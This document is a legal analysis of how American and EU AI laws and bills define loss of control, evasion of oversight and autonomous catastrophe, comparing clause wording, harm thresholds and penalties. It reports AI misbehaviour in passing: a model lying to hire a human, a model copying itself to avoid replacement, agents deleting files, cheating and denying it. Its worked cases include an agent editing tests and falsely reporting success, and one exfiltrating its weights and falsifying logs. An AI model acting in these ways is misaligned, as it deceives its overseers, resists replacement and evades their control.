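# Are Legal Definitions of Autonomous AI Catastrophe Too Broad or Too Vague?

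## What the clauses are and what is said against them

Several American AI laws and bills define a catastrophe, or an incident that a developer must report, partly by what an AI system does. Some provisions apply when a system acts with little or no human oversight, and others when it escapes or deceives the people responsible for it. Industry groups and some legal writers object that such wording covers everyday software, or that nobody can tell what it covers. How far they are right depends on the rest of the clause and on the legal consequences for a company when it applies.

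### Models, agents and the turn to conduct

Most of these texts concern frontier models, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as large, general-purpose systems that learn from vast datasets and serve many applications. A statute needs a more precise definition, and legislators usually base it on computing power. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than a set number of operations, often 10^26, to train it. This test is attractive because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

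An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between steps. An agent told to fix a bug in a program, for example, reads the code, edits files, runs tests and tries again, perhaps for hours, before a person looks at the result. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's frontier-model bill, describes developers as having already tried agents on tasks ranging from online shopping and scientific research to cyberattacks. Customers pay for agents because they don't have to supervise them. Some of these laws treat that lack of supervision as a sign of danger, which is the source of much of the dispute.

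A legislature could define catastrophe by results alone, as the European Union's AI Act nearly does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier-AI rules, lists the Act's "serious incidents", which include a death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. California's committee had a reason to add conduct. An expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already pose. The committee answered that frontier models can operate with almost no human prompting, and so could commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that search engines cannot. On this reasoning, the conduct words make the law narrower, because a billion-dollar loss connected with a frontier model counts only if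 it comes about through one of the listed behaviours.

A second reason is that deaths come too late to serve as a warning. In its SB 53 findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature presents incident reports as a way for government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge.

In July 2025 the committee's evidence for such behaviour came from tests. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off a website, and had told that person it was vision-impaired. Another model, due for replacement, had inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. The committee conceded that experts disagreed considerably about how large the risk was. The concern no longer rests on laboratory behaviour alone. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026)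 describes congressional reaction to a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which an OpenAI test had set off. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups cited models "escaping human oversight" in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards, though this is an advocates' letter and describes the incidents only in general terms.

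### Autonomy clauses and evasion clauses

An autonomy clause applies when a model acts with little or no human oversight. The one in SB 53 covers a frontier model that, with no meaningful human supervision, does something that would be theft if a person did it.

An evasion clause is a provision that applies when a model deceives its developer or user, or escapes or subverts their control. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has several, including one that covers a system that conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism. Many texts use "loss of control" for this kind of event or for unintended conduct generally, and the definition varies between them.

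Autonomy clauses are older than loss-of-control clauses. All six state bills in CSIS's comparison, including the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, cover serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out with little human control. Loss-of-control clauses first appeared in SB 53 and then spread to bills in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York.

The two clauses also differ in what else they require. Acting without supervision is innocent in itself, so SB 53 requires that the conduct also be a cyberattack or something that would be a crime if a human did it. Evading control already sounds like misconduct, and SB 53 requires no other misconduct alongside it. Much of the criticism is about whether the meaning of "evading" is really that clear.

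### The harm requirement

A harm requirement limits a clause to cases where deaths, injuries or damage above a stated level occur or are risked. SB 53 includes one in its central term, "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, arising in listed ways. The autonomy and evasion clauses describe two of those ways. A catastrophic risk can exist before anyone has died, but a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the authorities, only if it has caused death or bodily injury.

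The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that otherwise borrows heavily from SB 53, drops the condition and makes loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident whether or not anyone is harmed. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage for unintended conduct in general, but none for sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment or a "loss-of-control scenario".

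Suppose an engineer tells an agent to shut down, but the agent, which had instructions to finish its job, deletes another thousand old files before it halts. Under SB 53's loss-of-control provision, the developer has nothing to report because nobody was injured. Its lawyers must still decide whether this was a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act and whether it was interference with a lawful shutdown instruction under the Kill Switch Act.

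Loose wording about conduct therefore matters less when a definition also requires a minimum level of harm, because that requirement excludes nearly everything the loose wording would let in. Without it, the conduct wording alone determines what the definition covers. An objection that is weak against SB 53 can be strong against a bill that copies SB 53's language but omits the harm requirement.

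The floor means that a clause applies only after an injury, so it can't give early warning, which was one of the reasons for looking at conduct at all. For models that deceive their developers, SB 53 requires no injury, but the deception must demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

### Three complaints

Critics tend to conflate three complaints. A clause is over-inclusive if it covers conduct that the law's purpose gives no reason to cover. It is vague if a careful reader who knows all the facts still cannot tell what it covers. It is impossible to comply with if the developer cannot do what it requires, even if it is neither vague nor over-inclusive.

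An invented clause shows how far apart the first two are:

> A developer shall report every occasion on which its model takes ten actions in a row without human approval.

This is perfectly clear. A junior employee with the logs could apply it. It is also hopelessly broad, since it covers nearly every working session of every coding agent. Now change the trigger:

> A developer shall report every time its model acts with undue independence while connected to the controls of a nuclear power station.

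The clause now applies to very few models, perhaps none, but two careful readers with complete logs could still disagree about what counts as "undue". If better records would settle a doubt about whether the clause applies, the developer's problem is missing evidence, and rewriting the definition won't fix it.

A duty to report an incident within one hour of its happening, whether or not the developer knows of it, would be impossible to obey. Neither SB 53 nor the Kill Switch Act imposes such a duty. SB 53's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the Kill Switch Act's from when the company becomes aware of it, so the complaint that nobody can report what they have not found fails against both. The objection of impossibility has more force against a duty to keep the power to shut a model down, because a developer that has published a model's weights, the numerical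 parameters that training produces, cannot shut down the copies running on other people's machines.

Each problem also needs a different fix: a drafter adds conditions to narrow a broad clause, defines terms to clarify a vague one, and changes the duty itself if it is impossible to meet. These fixes can conflict, because a word added to narrow a clause can make it vaguer. "Undue" was added to the second version to narrow it and carries that risk, as do words such as "material" and "meaningful" in real statutes.

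In his message vetoing SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, Newsom objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, which is a complaint of over-inclusiveness. He also objected that the bill would miss smaller, specialised models that might prove equally dangerous. This is a complaint of under-inclusiveness, meaning that the bill failed to cover conduct that its purpose gave reason to cover. In the passages of the message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, Newsom criticised the choice of models and uses. He did not complain of vagueness or object to any autonomy or evasion clause, so these passages support today's objectors less than they may first appear to.

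### What can hang on a clause

A definition has legal effect only when another provision attaches a consequence to it. In the current texts, those consequences range from paperwork to criminal prosecution. The details below about the FRONTIER Act's orders and penalties come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Consequence | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | SB 53: a large developer publishes its plan for managing catastrophic risk, and sends the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months |
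| Incident report | SB 53: within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Kill Switch Act: within 15 days of awareness |
| Shutdown order | Kill Switch Act: the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to shut a system down after an incident. FRONTIER Act: the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model's development or use, for 45 days provisionally and 90 days by final order |
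| Civil penalty | Kill Switch Act: up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency-order provisions. FRONTIER Act: up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million where an emergency order is involved |
| Criminal liability, which can mean prison | FRONTIER Act: wilful violations of the emergency-order section |

The harm a loose definition does depends on what the definition triggers. If SB 53's wording leads a developer to file an unnecessary report, the developer and the state lose a little time, and the report is exempt from California's public records law. But an official who shuts down a model because of loose wording interrupts the work of every customer who relies on it. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this danger by directing the Secretary to consider whether shutdown measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

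The Kill Switch Act nonetheless uses a single definition, "covered incident", for both the 15-day report and the shutdown order. The order must be proportionate, but a petition against it does not suspend it, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control alone leads to a report, while an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which includes a floor of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Equally loose wording about control is therefore much less dangerous to a developer under the FRONTIER Act than under the Kill Switch Act.

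Even a reporting duty can be a heavy burden if the penalty for missing a report is large. The penalty here can reach $1 million a day, so developers have good reason to care what "loss of control" means. A broad definition can also do good by protecting more whistleblowers, since the July 2025 version of SB 53 protected employees who disclosed that their company's activities posed a catastrophic risk.

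### From SB 1047 to the federal bills

- September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability, and its penalties started at up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. It never became law.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor built on publication and reporting. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing. CSIS gives January 2027, but in the statute that is when the first annual reports by state officials fall due.
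- 2025, in Congress: a bill proposed that the Department of Energy test models above 10^26 operations for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior" among them.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Legislators added loss of control afterwards, in a chapter amendment, New York's device for revising a law the governor has just signed.
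- First half of 2026: Illinois approved SB 315, which also covers loss of control and makes third-party evaluation compulsory.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws.
- July 2026: the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act followed within days of each other. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the second came just after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving its own models. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, pointed to autonomous "agentic" systems in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).
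- September 2026: Newsom signed two more California laws, SB 813 on independent verification and AB 1405 on AI auditors. LaCasse points out that neither contains a kill switch.

None of the federal texts had become law by early December 2026. Senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September, but the talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If the FRONTIER Act returns, it is especially worth watching for state drafters, because it would bar states from imposing their own new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it has in mind.

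## How the clauses are worded, part by part

The phrases people quote from these laws, such as "loss of control", are usually a small part of the clause. What they cover depends on conditions that may appear several lines earlier, in another definition, or in the section on penalties. If they miss one of those conditions, critics will object to the clause for covering more than it does, and companies may file reports that the law doesn't require.

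### Eight questions

It helps to start from the legal consequence and work backwards. Find the sentence that obliges somebody to do something, look up the defined term it relies on, and then look up any defined terms inside that definition. Eight questions then cover most of what matters:

1. Who acts? It may be a model, a developer or a thief, and the text may count only models and companies above a certain size.
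2. What conduct does the text describe?
3. Whose instruction or intention is the baseline? Conduct is unauthorised or unintended only relative to someone, such as the developer, the user, or the operator that runs the system.
4. How much human oversight must be missing?
5. What harm does the text require, and must it have happened or is a risk enough?
6. In what context must the conduct occur?
7. What does the text exclude?
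8. What legal consequence follows, and for whom?

A condition in the opening words of a definition applies to every item listed below it, while a condition inside one item normally applies only to that item. When "or" joins the items, meeting one of them is enough. "Including" normally introduces examples, which don't limit the general words before them.

SB 53's evasion clause reads, in full, "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The clause is part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing that risk. The definition opens with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, then lists three things a model might do to cause that much harm. Evasion is one of the three, so it counts only when the risk meets the threshold.

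The other answers follow from the same opening words. The model does the evading, but the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of it must materially contribute to the harm. The risk must be foreseeable and material, but nothing has to have happened yet. The harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate evasions costing $2 million each would not add up to a catastrophe. The clause has no condition about oversight or context. A model that evades its developer's monitoring and does nothing else has not created a catastrophic risk under this definition, although the evasion might be evidence of one.

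### The versions

These texts changed between drafts, so an undated quotation often comes from a superseded version. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 as the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The final version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed the legislature on 28 and 29 August 2024. This section quotes SB 53 as Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025). On the same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

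New York has two versions of the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the original in June 2025. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the compromise adopted much of SB 53. The compromise amendment, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), is dated 8 January 2026. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The amendment repeals the original article and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

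This section uses the July 2026 prints of the two U.S. House bills, the FRONTIER Act (22 July) and the AI Kill Switch Act (13 July). The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft, so its definitions are worth checking against the FRONTIER Act, which followed a month later.

The European Union splits its rules between two documents. The AI Act defines a serious incident. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes loss of control as a risk.

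| Clause | Conduct | Baseline | Missing oversight | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024: hazardous capability | Conduct that would violate the Penal Code | Criminal law | "Autonomously" | Capability to enable $500 million in damage |
| SB 1047, February 2024: safety incident | "Sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" | User's request | "Autonomously" | None |
| SB 1047, August 2024: critical harm | Conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Criminal law | "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
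| SB 1047, August 2024: safety incident | Any behaviour the user did not request | User's request | "Autonomously" | Demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE, as passed in 2025: critical harm | Much as in SB 1047, August 2024 | Criminal law | No meaningful intervention | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE, as passed in 2025: safety incident | Any behaviour the user did not request | User's request | Autonomous | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm |
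| SB 53 and amended RAISE: catastrophic risk, autonomy clause | Cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | Criminal law | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE: catastrophic risk, evasion clause | "Evading the control" | Developer or user | No condition | The same |
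| SB 53 and amended RAISE: incident, loss of control | Undefined | Not stated | No condition | Death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE: incident, deception | Deceptive techniques to subvert controls or monitoring | Developer | No condition | Evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk |
| S. 2938: loss-of-control scenario | Seven alternatives | Designers or operators | No condition | None in six; "harmful to humanity" in one |
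| FRONTIER Act: incident, loss of control | Undefined | Not stated | No condition | None |
| Kill Switch Act: loss-of-control scenario | Pursuing an unintended goal | Developer or operator | No condition | None |
| EU Code: loss of control | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Humans in general | No condition | None; it is a risk to assess |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Any incident or malfunction | None | No condition | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and some other listed results |

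### Where the harm condition sits

SB 1047 shows why an item in a list is hard to judge apart from the list's opening words. The February 2024 version required developers to report a model that autonomously engaged in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. The final version dropped "sustained" and "unsafe", so the item covered any autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user". But it also added opening words that limited reporting to an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Without that condition, the clause would have become much broader.

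Each version covers cases that the other misses. The February text would have required a developer to report an agent that spent a night deleting its user's files, because that is a sustained sequence of unsafe behaviour. The August text would require a report only if the episode showed a greater danger of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A single unrequested probe of a power grid's controls could well meet the August test but fail the February one, because one action is hardly a sustained sequence.

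The August condition is also awkwardly worded. It covers an incident that raises the risk of a critical harm "occurring by means of" the listed behaviours. If the quoted words modify the incident, the model must already have misbehaved. If they modify the harm, anything that makes future misbehaviour more likely might qualify, such as the loss of a monitoring tool. The original RAISE Act avoided this problem by requiring an incident of a listed kind that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. This wording also changed the test from whether the event increased the danger to whether it revealed an existing one. SB 53's deception clause follows the RAISE pattern, using the verb "demonstrates".

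The legislature added SB 53's requirement of an actual injury for loss-of-control incidents late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (11 September 2025), lists this among changes meant to address opponents' concerns and describes it as limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for both loss of control and stolen or tampered model weights.

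The loss-of-control item in SB 53 counts only death and bodily injury, so it would not apply if a model escaped its developer's control and caused $400 million in property damage but hurt nobody. Another item covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it is unclear from the text whether the harm itself must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion, or whether it is enough that a foreseeable risk of that size came true in part. Under the second reading, the $400 million escape would be reportable.

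Penalty sections can also contain harm conditions. SB 1047 set some fines on developers as a percentage of the computing cost of training, up to 30 per cent for repeat violations. These fines applied only to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose only violation was filing an incident report late, with nobody in danger, faced a possible court order but not the percentage fine.

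### Whose control, and whose intention

SB 53 refers to a model "evading" control in its definition of catastrophic risk and to "loss" of control in its list of incidents, but defines neither term. Only the first necessarily describes something the model does, since control can be lost for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. A third expression appears in the duties, which require a large developer's plan to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. Lawyers will ask whether the legislature meant three different things, and there is a respectable argument that it did not.

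It is unclear whether "loss of control" covers theft. If thieves copy a model and run it on their own machines, its developer has plainly lost control of it in the everyday sense. But two features of SB 53 suggest that theft may not count. A separate item already deals with unauthorised access to model weights, and a legislative finding mentions "loss of control" in a sentence about "malicious uses and malfunctions", which fits a malfunctioning model at least as well as a stolen one. New York's legislators copied the definitions word for word but ended the finding at "catastrophic risks", leaving out the mention of "loss of control". The phrase could therefore end up with different meanings in California and New York.

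Whom a clause names matters as much as which verb it uses. SB 53's deception item covers only deception "against the frontier developer", so a model that lies to its customers falls outside it. The evasion clause, by contrast, covers evading the control of a developer "or" a user, who may want opposite things. On a very literal reading, a model that refuses a user's order because of its developer's safety rules has evaded the user's control while submitting to the developer's. SB 53's casualty threshold keeps this reading from mattering in practice, but it would matter in a bill that kept the phrase and dropped the threshold.

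The Kill Switch Act's core definition of a loss-of-control scenario is that a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The definition leaves out the user's intent. Suppose a fraudster persuades an agent to empty strangers' bank accounts. The agent does exactly what its user wants, but neither its developer nor the business operating it intended that goal. Under the bill's literal wording, this is a loss-of-control scenario, although most people would call it misuse. SB 1047's clause on autonomous behaviour would not have covered it, because that clause compared the system's behaviour with the user's request.

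### How little oversight, and which crimes

The autonomy clauses derive from one another, but the wording about oversight changed with each version. SB 1047 at first used only the word "autonomously". By August 2024, its harm definition applied to a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The original RAISE Act required the absence of meaningful human intervention, which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* highlights in its summary. SB 53 has "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the FRONTIER Act shortens this to "no meaningful human oversight or intervention".

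"Limited" and "no meaningful" differ in degree, and they also change how "or" works. A model arguably acts with limited oversight, intervention or supervision if any one of the three is limited, but it acts with no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision only if all three are missing. If an employee watches an agent's screen all day but never touches the keyboard, her supervision may be enough to take the agent's conduct outside the clause in SB 53. It probably would not have been enough under the original RAISE Act, since she did not intervene.

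The list of crimes shrank over the same period. The February 2024 text covered any conduct that would violate the Penal Code, which includes many minor offences. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the clause covered only serious or violent felonies committed "with the requisite mental state". The August text widened the clause again to crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, but added that the conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or loss of or damage to property. SB 53 covers four named offences and cyberattacks, but neither it nor the FRONTIER Act defines a cyberattack.

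### Seven alternatives and one "high-stakes" example

Critics who want an example of a broad definition can find one in S. 2938. A loss-of-control scenario exists if an AI system does any one of these things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
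- operates outside its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm. The earlier items don't appear to require it, since each is a complete description joined to the rest by "or". A program that breaks a formatting rule has deviated from a rule even if it does not harm humanity. A defender of the bill could argue that "otherwise" makes the earlier items examples of behaviour harmful to humanity, but that reading is strained. The definition also applies to any "artificial intelligence system", which the bill defines as a model, program or tool of any size.

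Under the bill's definition, a misbehaving spreadsheet assistant counts as a loss of control, but its developer would not be fined for that. Loss-of-control scenarios only help to define the "adverse AI incidents" whose likelihood the Department of Energy's testing programme would estimate. The fine, at least $1 million a day, is for refusing to take part, withholding requested information, or deploying a model while doing either. The bill sets no pass mark for the tests and does not require developers to report incidents. The broad definition could still do harm later, because the department would use the results to recommend licensing rules and even to draw up options for nationalisation, and estimates inflated by trivial rule-breaking would be a poor basis for either.

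The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control is broader than a quick reading may suggest. It starts with the pursuit of an unintended goal, continues with "including with respect to any of the following", and then gives four examples. The words "in a context relating to critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context" limit only the example about a system disobeying instructions. The general rule has no such limit, and neither do the examples about a system altering safety restrictions, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gaining access to its own model weights.

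A company's lawyer would answer that courts dislike reading words as pointless, and that "high-stakes" is pointless if disobedience counts in every context anyway. "High-stakes" can still have an effect, because disobeying an instruction isn't always the same as pursuing a different goal. For example, a system told to use one database may use another by mistake while still trying to finish the assigned job. On this reading, disobedience in a high-stakes setting always counts, because the clause gives it as an example, while disobedience elsewhere counts only if the system was pursuing a different goal. This seems the best reading of a clumsy sentence, but it still covers unintended goals in every setting, however trivial.

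### Exclusions and consequences

| Text | Models and companies | Testing exclusion | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, plus some fine-tuned models | None in the incident definition | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable; 72-hour report |
| RAISE, as passed in 2025 | Largest developers | None in the incident definition | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable; 72-hour report |
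| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Deception only: evaluations designed to elicit it | Published plan; 15-day report |
| Amended RAISE | As SB 53, but exempts academic research at accredited New York universities | As SB 53 | Published plan; 72-hour report |
| S. 2938 | Over 10^26 operations | None | Compulsory testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | As SB 53 | 72-hour report |
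| Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing cost; company earns at least $500 million from the technology | Red-teaming or other structured testing | 15-day report; possible shutdown order |
| EU Code | General-purpose models with systemic risk | None in the loss-of-control description | Risk assessment; separate incident reports |

The testing exclusions differ considerably in scope. SB 53 excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceives its developer during an ordinary test of its programming skill, the exclusion does not apply, and the developer must consider whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act excludes whatever happens in red-teaming, meaning adversarial testing in a controlled environment, "or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming carefully but leaves "other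 structured testing" undefined, so the scope of the exclusion depends on how that phrase is read. The bill also does not specify whether the exclusion still applies if a model gets out of the controlled environment during a test.

The Kill Switch Act may also miss models that no customer has used. It covers a company only if the company makes "such technology" available to third parties and earns at least $500 million from it, so an unreleased model cannot bring a company under the bill on its own. A company might still be covered because of an earlier product, but it is arguable whether its incident duties would then extend to the unreleased model. SB 53 avoids this problem by expressly referring to internal use.

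New York's amendments to the RAISE Act left its definitions recognisable but greatly changed their legal consequences. The original Act barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, 2025), so a dispute about the autonomy clause could have decided whether a product reached the market. The amended Act has no such ban, and the equivalent clause now governs what a developer must assess, publish and report. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

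The amended Act requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. Its section on fines, however, covers only a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller developers must report but can't be fined under that section for failing to. The FRONTIER Act's reporting penalty applies to frontier developers of any size.

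An incident is not in itself a violation under any of these reporting rules. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company breaks the law by failing to report, lacking the required shutdown capability or disobeying an order. It is not liable for a trivial violation or technical defect, such as a missing signature on a report, if it corrects the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Even then, the incident can lead to a shutdown order.

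Unlike most of the American texts, the European rules separate the duty to assess risks from the duty to report incidents. In the Code, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the listed sources of this risk include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. That language is broad, but the duty attached to it is to assess and reduce a risk. Incident reporting depends mainly on results, with deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the kind of harm. A model's conduct affects reporting mainly through the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying out its own weights. A drafter who worries that loose descriptions of conduct will generate pointless reports could adopt this arrangement without narrowing the descriptions.

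Officials will have little power to fix the American wording once it is law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary revise which companies and technologies it covers, the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the size thresholds, and S. 2938 would allow a new definition of an advanced system with Congress's approval. None of these provisions mentions the conduct definitions. New York comes closest to an exception, because its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the whole Act and could use them to explain what "loss of control" means.

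## Testing whether a clause catches ordinary agents and malfunctions

A drafter can check in an afternoon whether a clause is too broad. The drafter lists some everyday events that nobody would call a catastrophe, checks each one against every element of the clause, and counts how many the clause covers. The drafter then looks up what each covered event would mean for the company, because ten events that add a line to an annual summary may matter less than one that lets an official switch off a product.

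A few precautions keep the test honest:

- Choose the cases before studying the clause, because it is easy to pick cases that suit the answer you want.
- Assume that the model and the company are large enough to be covered. Otherwise the size threshold decides everything and the conduct wording goes untested.
- Use the broadest reading that an official could defend. For SB 53 this is more than caution, since the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text as enacted, requires a liberal construction of the Act.
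- Make sure you have the right definition. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, and the version in its whistleblower chapter has no computing threshold and counts property damage when somebody steals model weights.
- Include one case that the clause plainly ought to cover. A clause with no hits at all may be well drafted or may be useless, and this case helps to tell which.

### Six cases

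Every system in the cases below runs on a frontier model that cost over $100 million in computing power, and the company behind it earns more than $500 million a year from the model. Each case happens in ordinary use, outside any test, and nobody is hurt.

1. Deleted database: a coding agent has instructions to leave live databases alone. It deletes one while clearing disk space, and the customer spends a day and $40,000 restoring it.
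2. Generous support bot: a customer-service bot promises a $300 refund that company policy forbids.
3. Overnight agent: an agent works for eight hours with nobody watching, finishes the job and does nothing else.
4. Edited tests: a user asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests. The agent edits the tests instead and reports that the program works.
5. Billing bug: a programmer's mistake in the billing code around a chatbot charges 10,000 customers twice. The model itself does nothing wrong.
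6. Copied weights: an agent copies its own weights to an outside server and writes false entries in its developer's activity log to hide the copying. This is the case a clause ought to cover.

The details of the deletion and cheating cases are invented, but real agents have behaved in similar ways. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

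### Running the cases through three texts

| Case | S. 2938: loss-of-control scenario | SB 53: catastrophic risk or critical safety incident | Kill Switch Act: covered incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Yes: contrary to instructions | No: no injury, and a tiny loss | Arguable: wrong method, but perhaps the right goal |
| Generous support bot | Yes: broke the operator's rule | No | Probably not: it was still trying to serve the customer |
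| Overnight agent | No | No: no crime or cyberattack | No |
| Edited tests | Yes: pursued a different goal | No: no materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes: pursued a different goal |
| Billing bug | Arguable: depends on whether the billing code is part of the "AI system" | No | No: a bug has no goal |
| Copied weights | Yes | Probably: deceived its developer to defeat monitoring | Yes |

None of the three texts covers the overnight agent. S. 2938 lists seven kinds of loss of control, and working unsupervised isn't one of them. SB 53 mentions the absence of meaningful human oversight, but only together with a cyberattack or one of four crimes. So the complaint that these texts treat unsupervised work as a catastrophe in itself is wrong. The everyday cases that do count are malfunctions, whether or not anyone was supervising.

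SB 53 covers none of the everyday cases, and some would fall outside it even if the losses were enormous. If the billing bug cost customers $2 billion, it would still be excluded, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A scandal over the support bot's promise could take $2 billion off the company's market value, but the Act does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property.

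SB 53 is less clear about the copied weights. Its items on stolen weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, so neither applies. The deception item could apply, but only if the episode demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk. Most lawyers would probably advise a developer to report a model that had copied itself out and falsified the log, but it isn't certain that the statute requires this.

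S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill that would set up a federal testing programme, catches the most cases, and two of its features widen it further. It covers attempts as well as completed incidents, so it might also catch a support bot that tries to issue a forbidden refund and fails. The edited tests would probably fall under two categories, because the bill has a separate one, "scheming behavior", for deceiving designers or operators.

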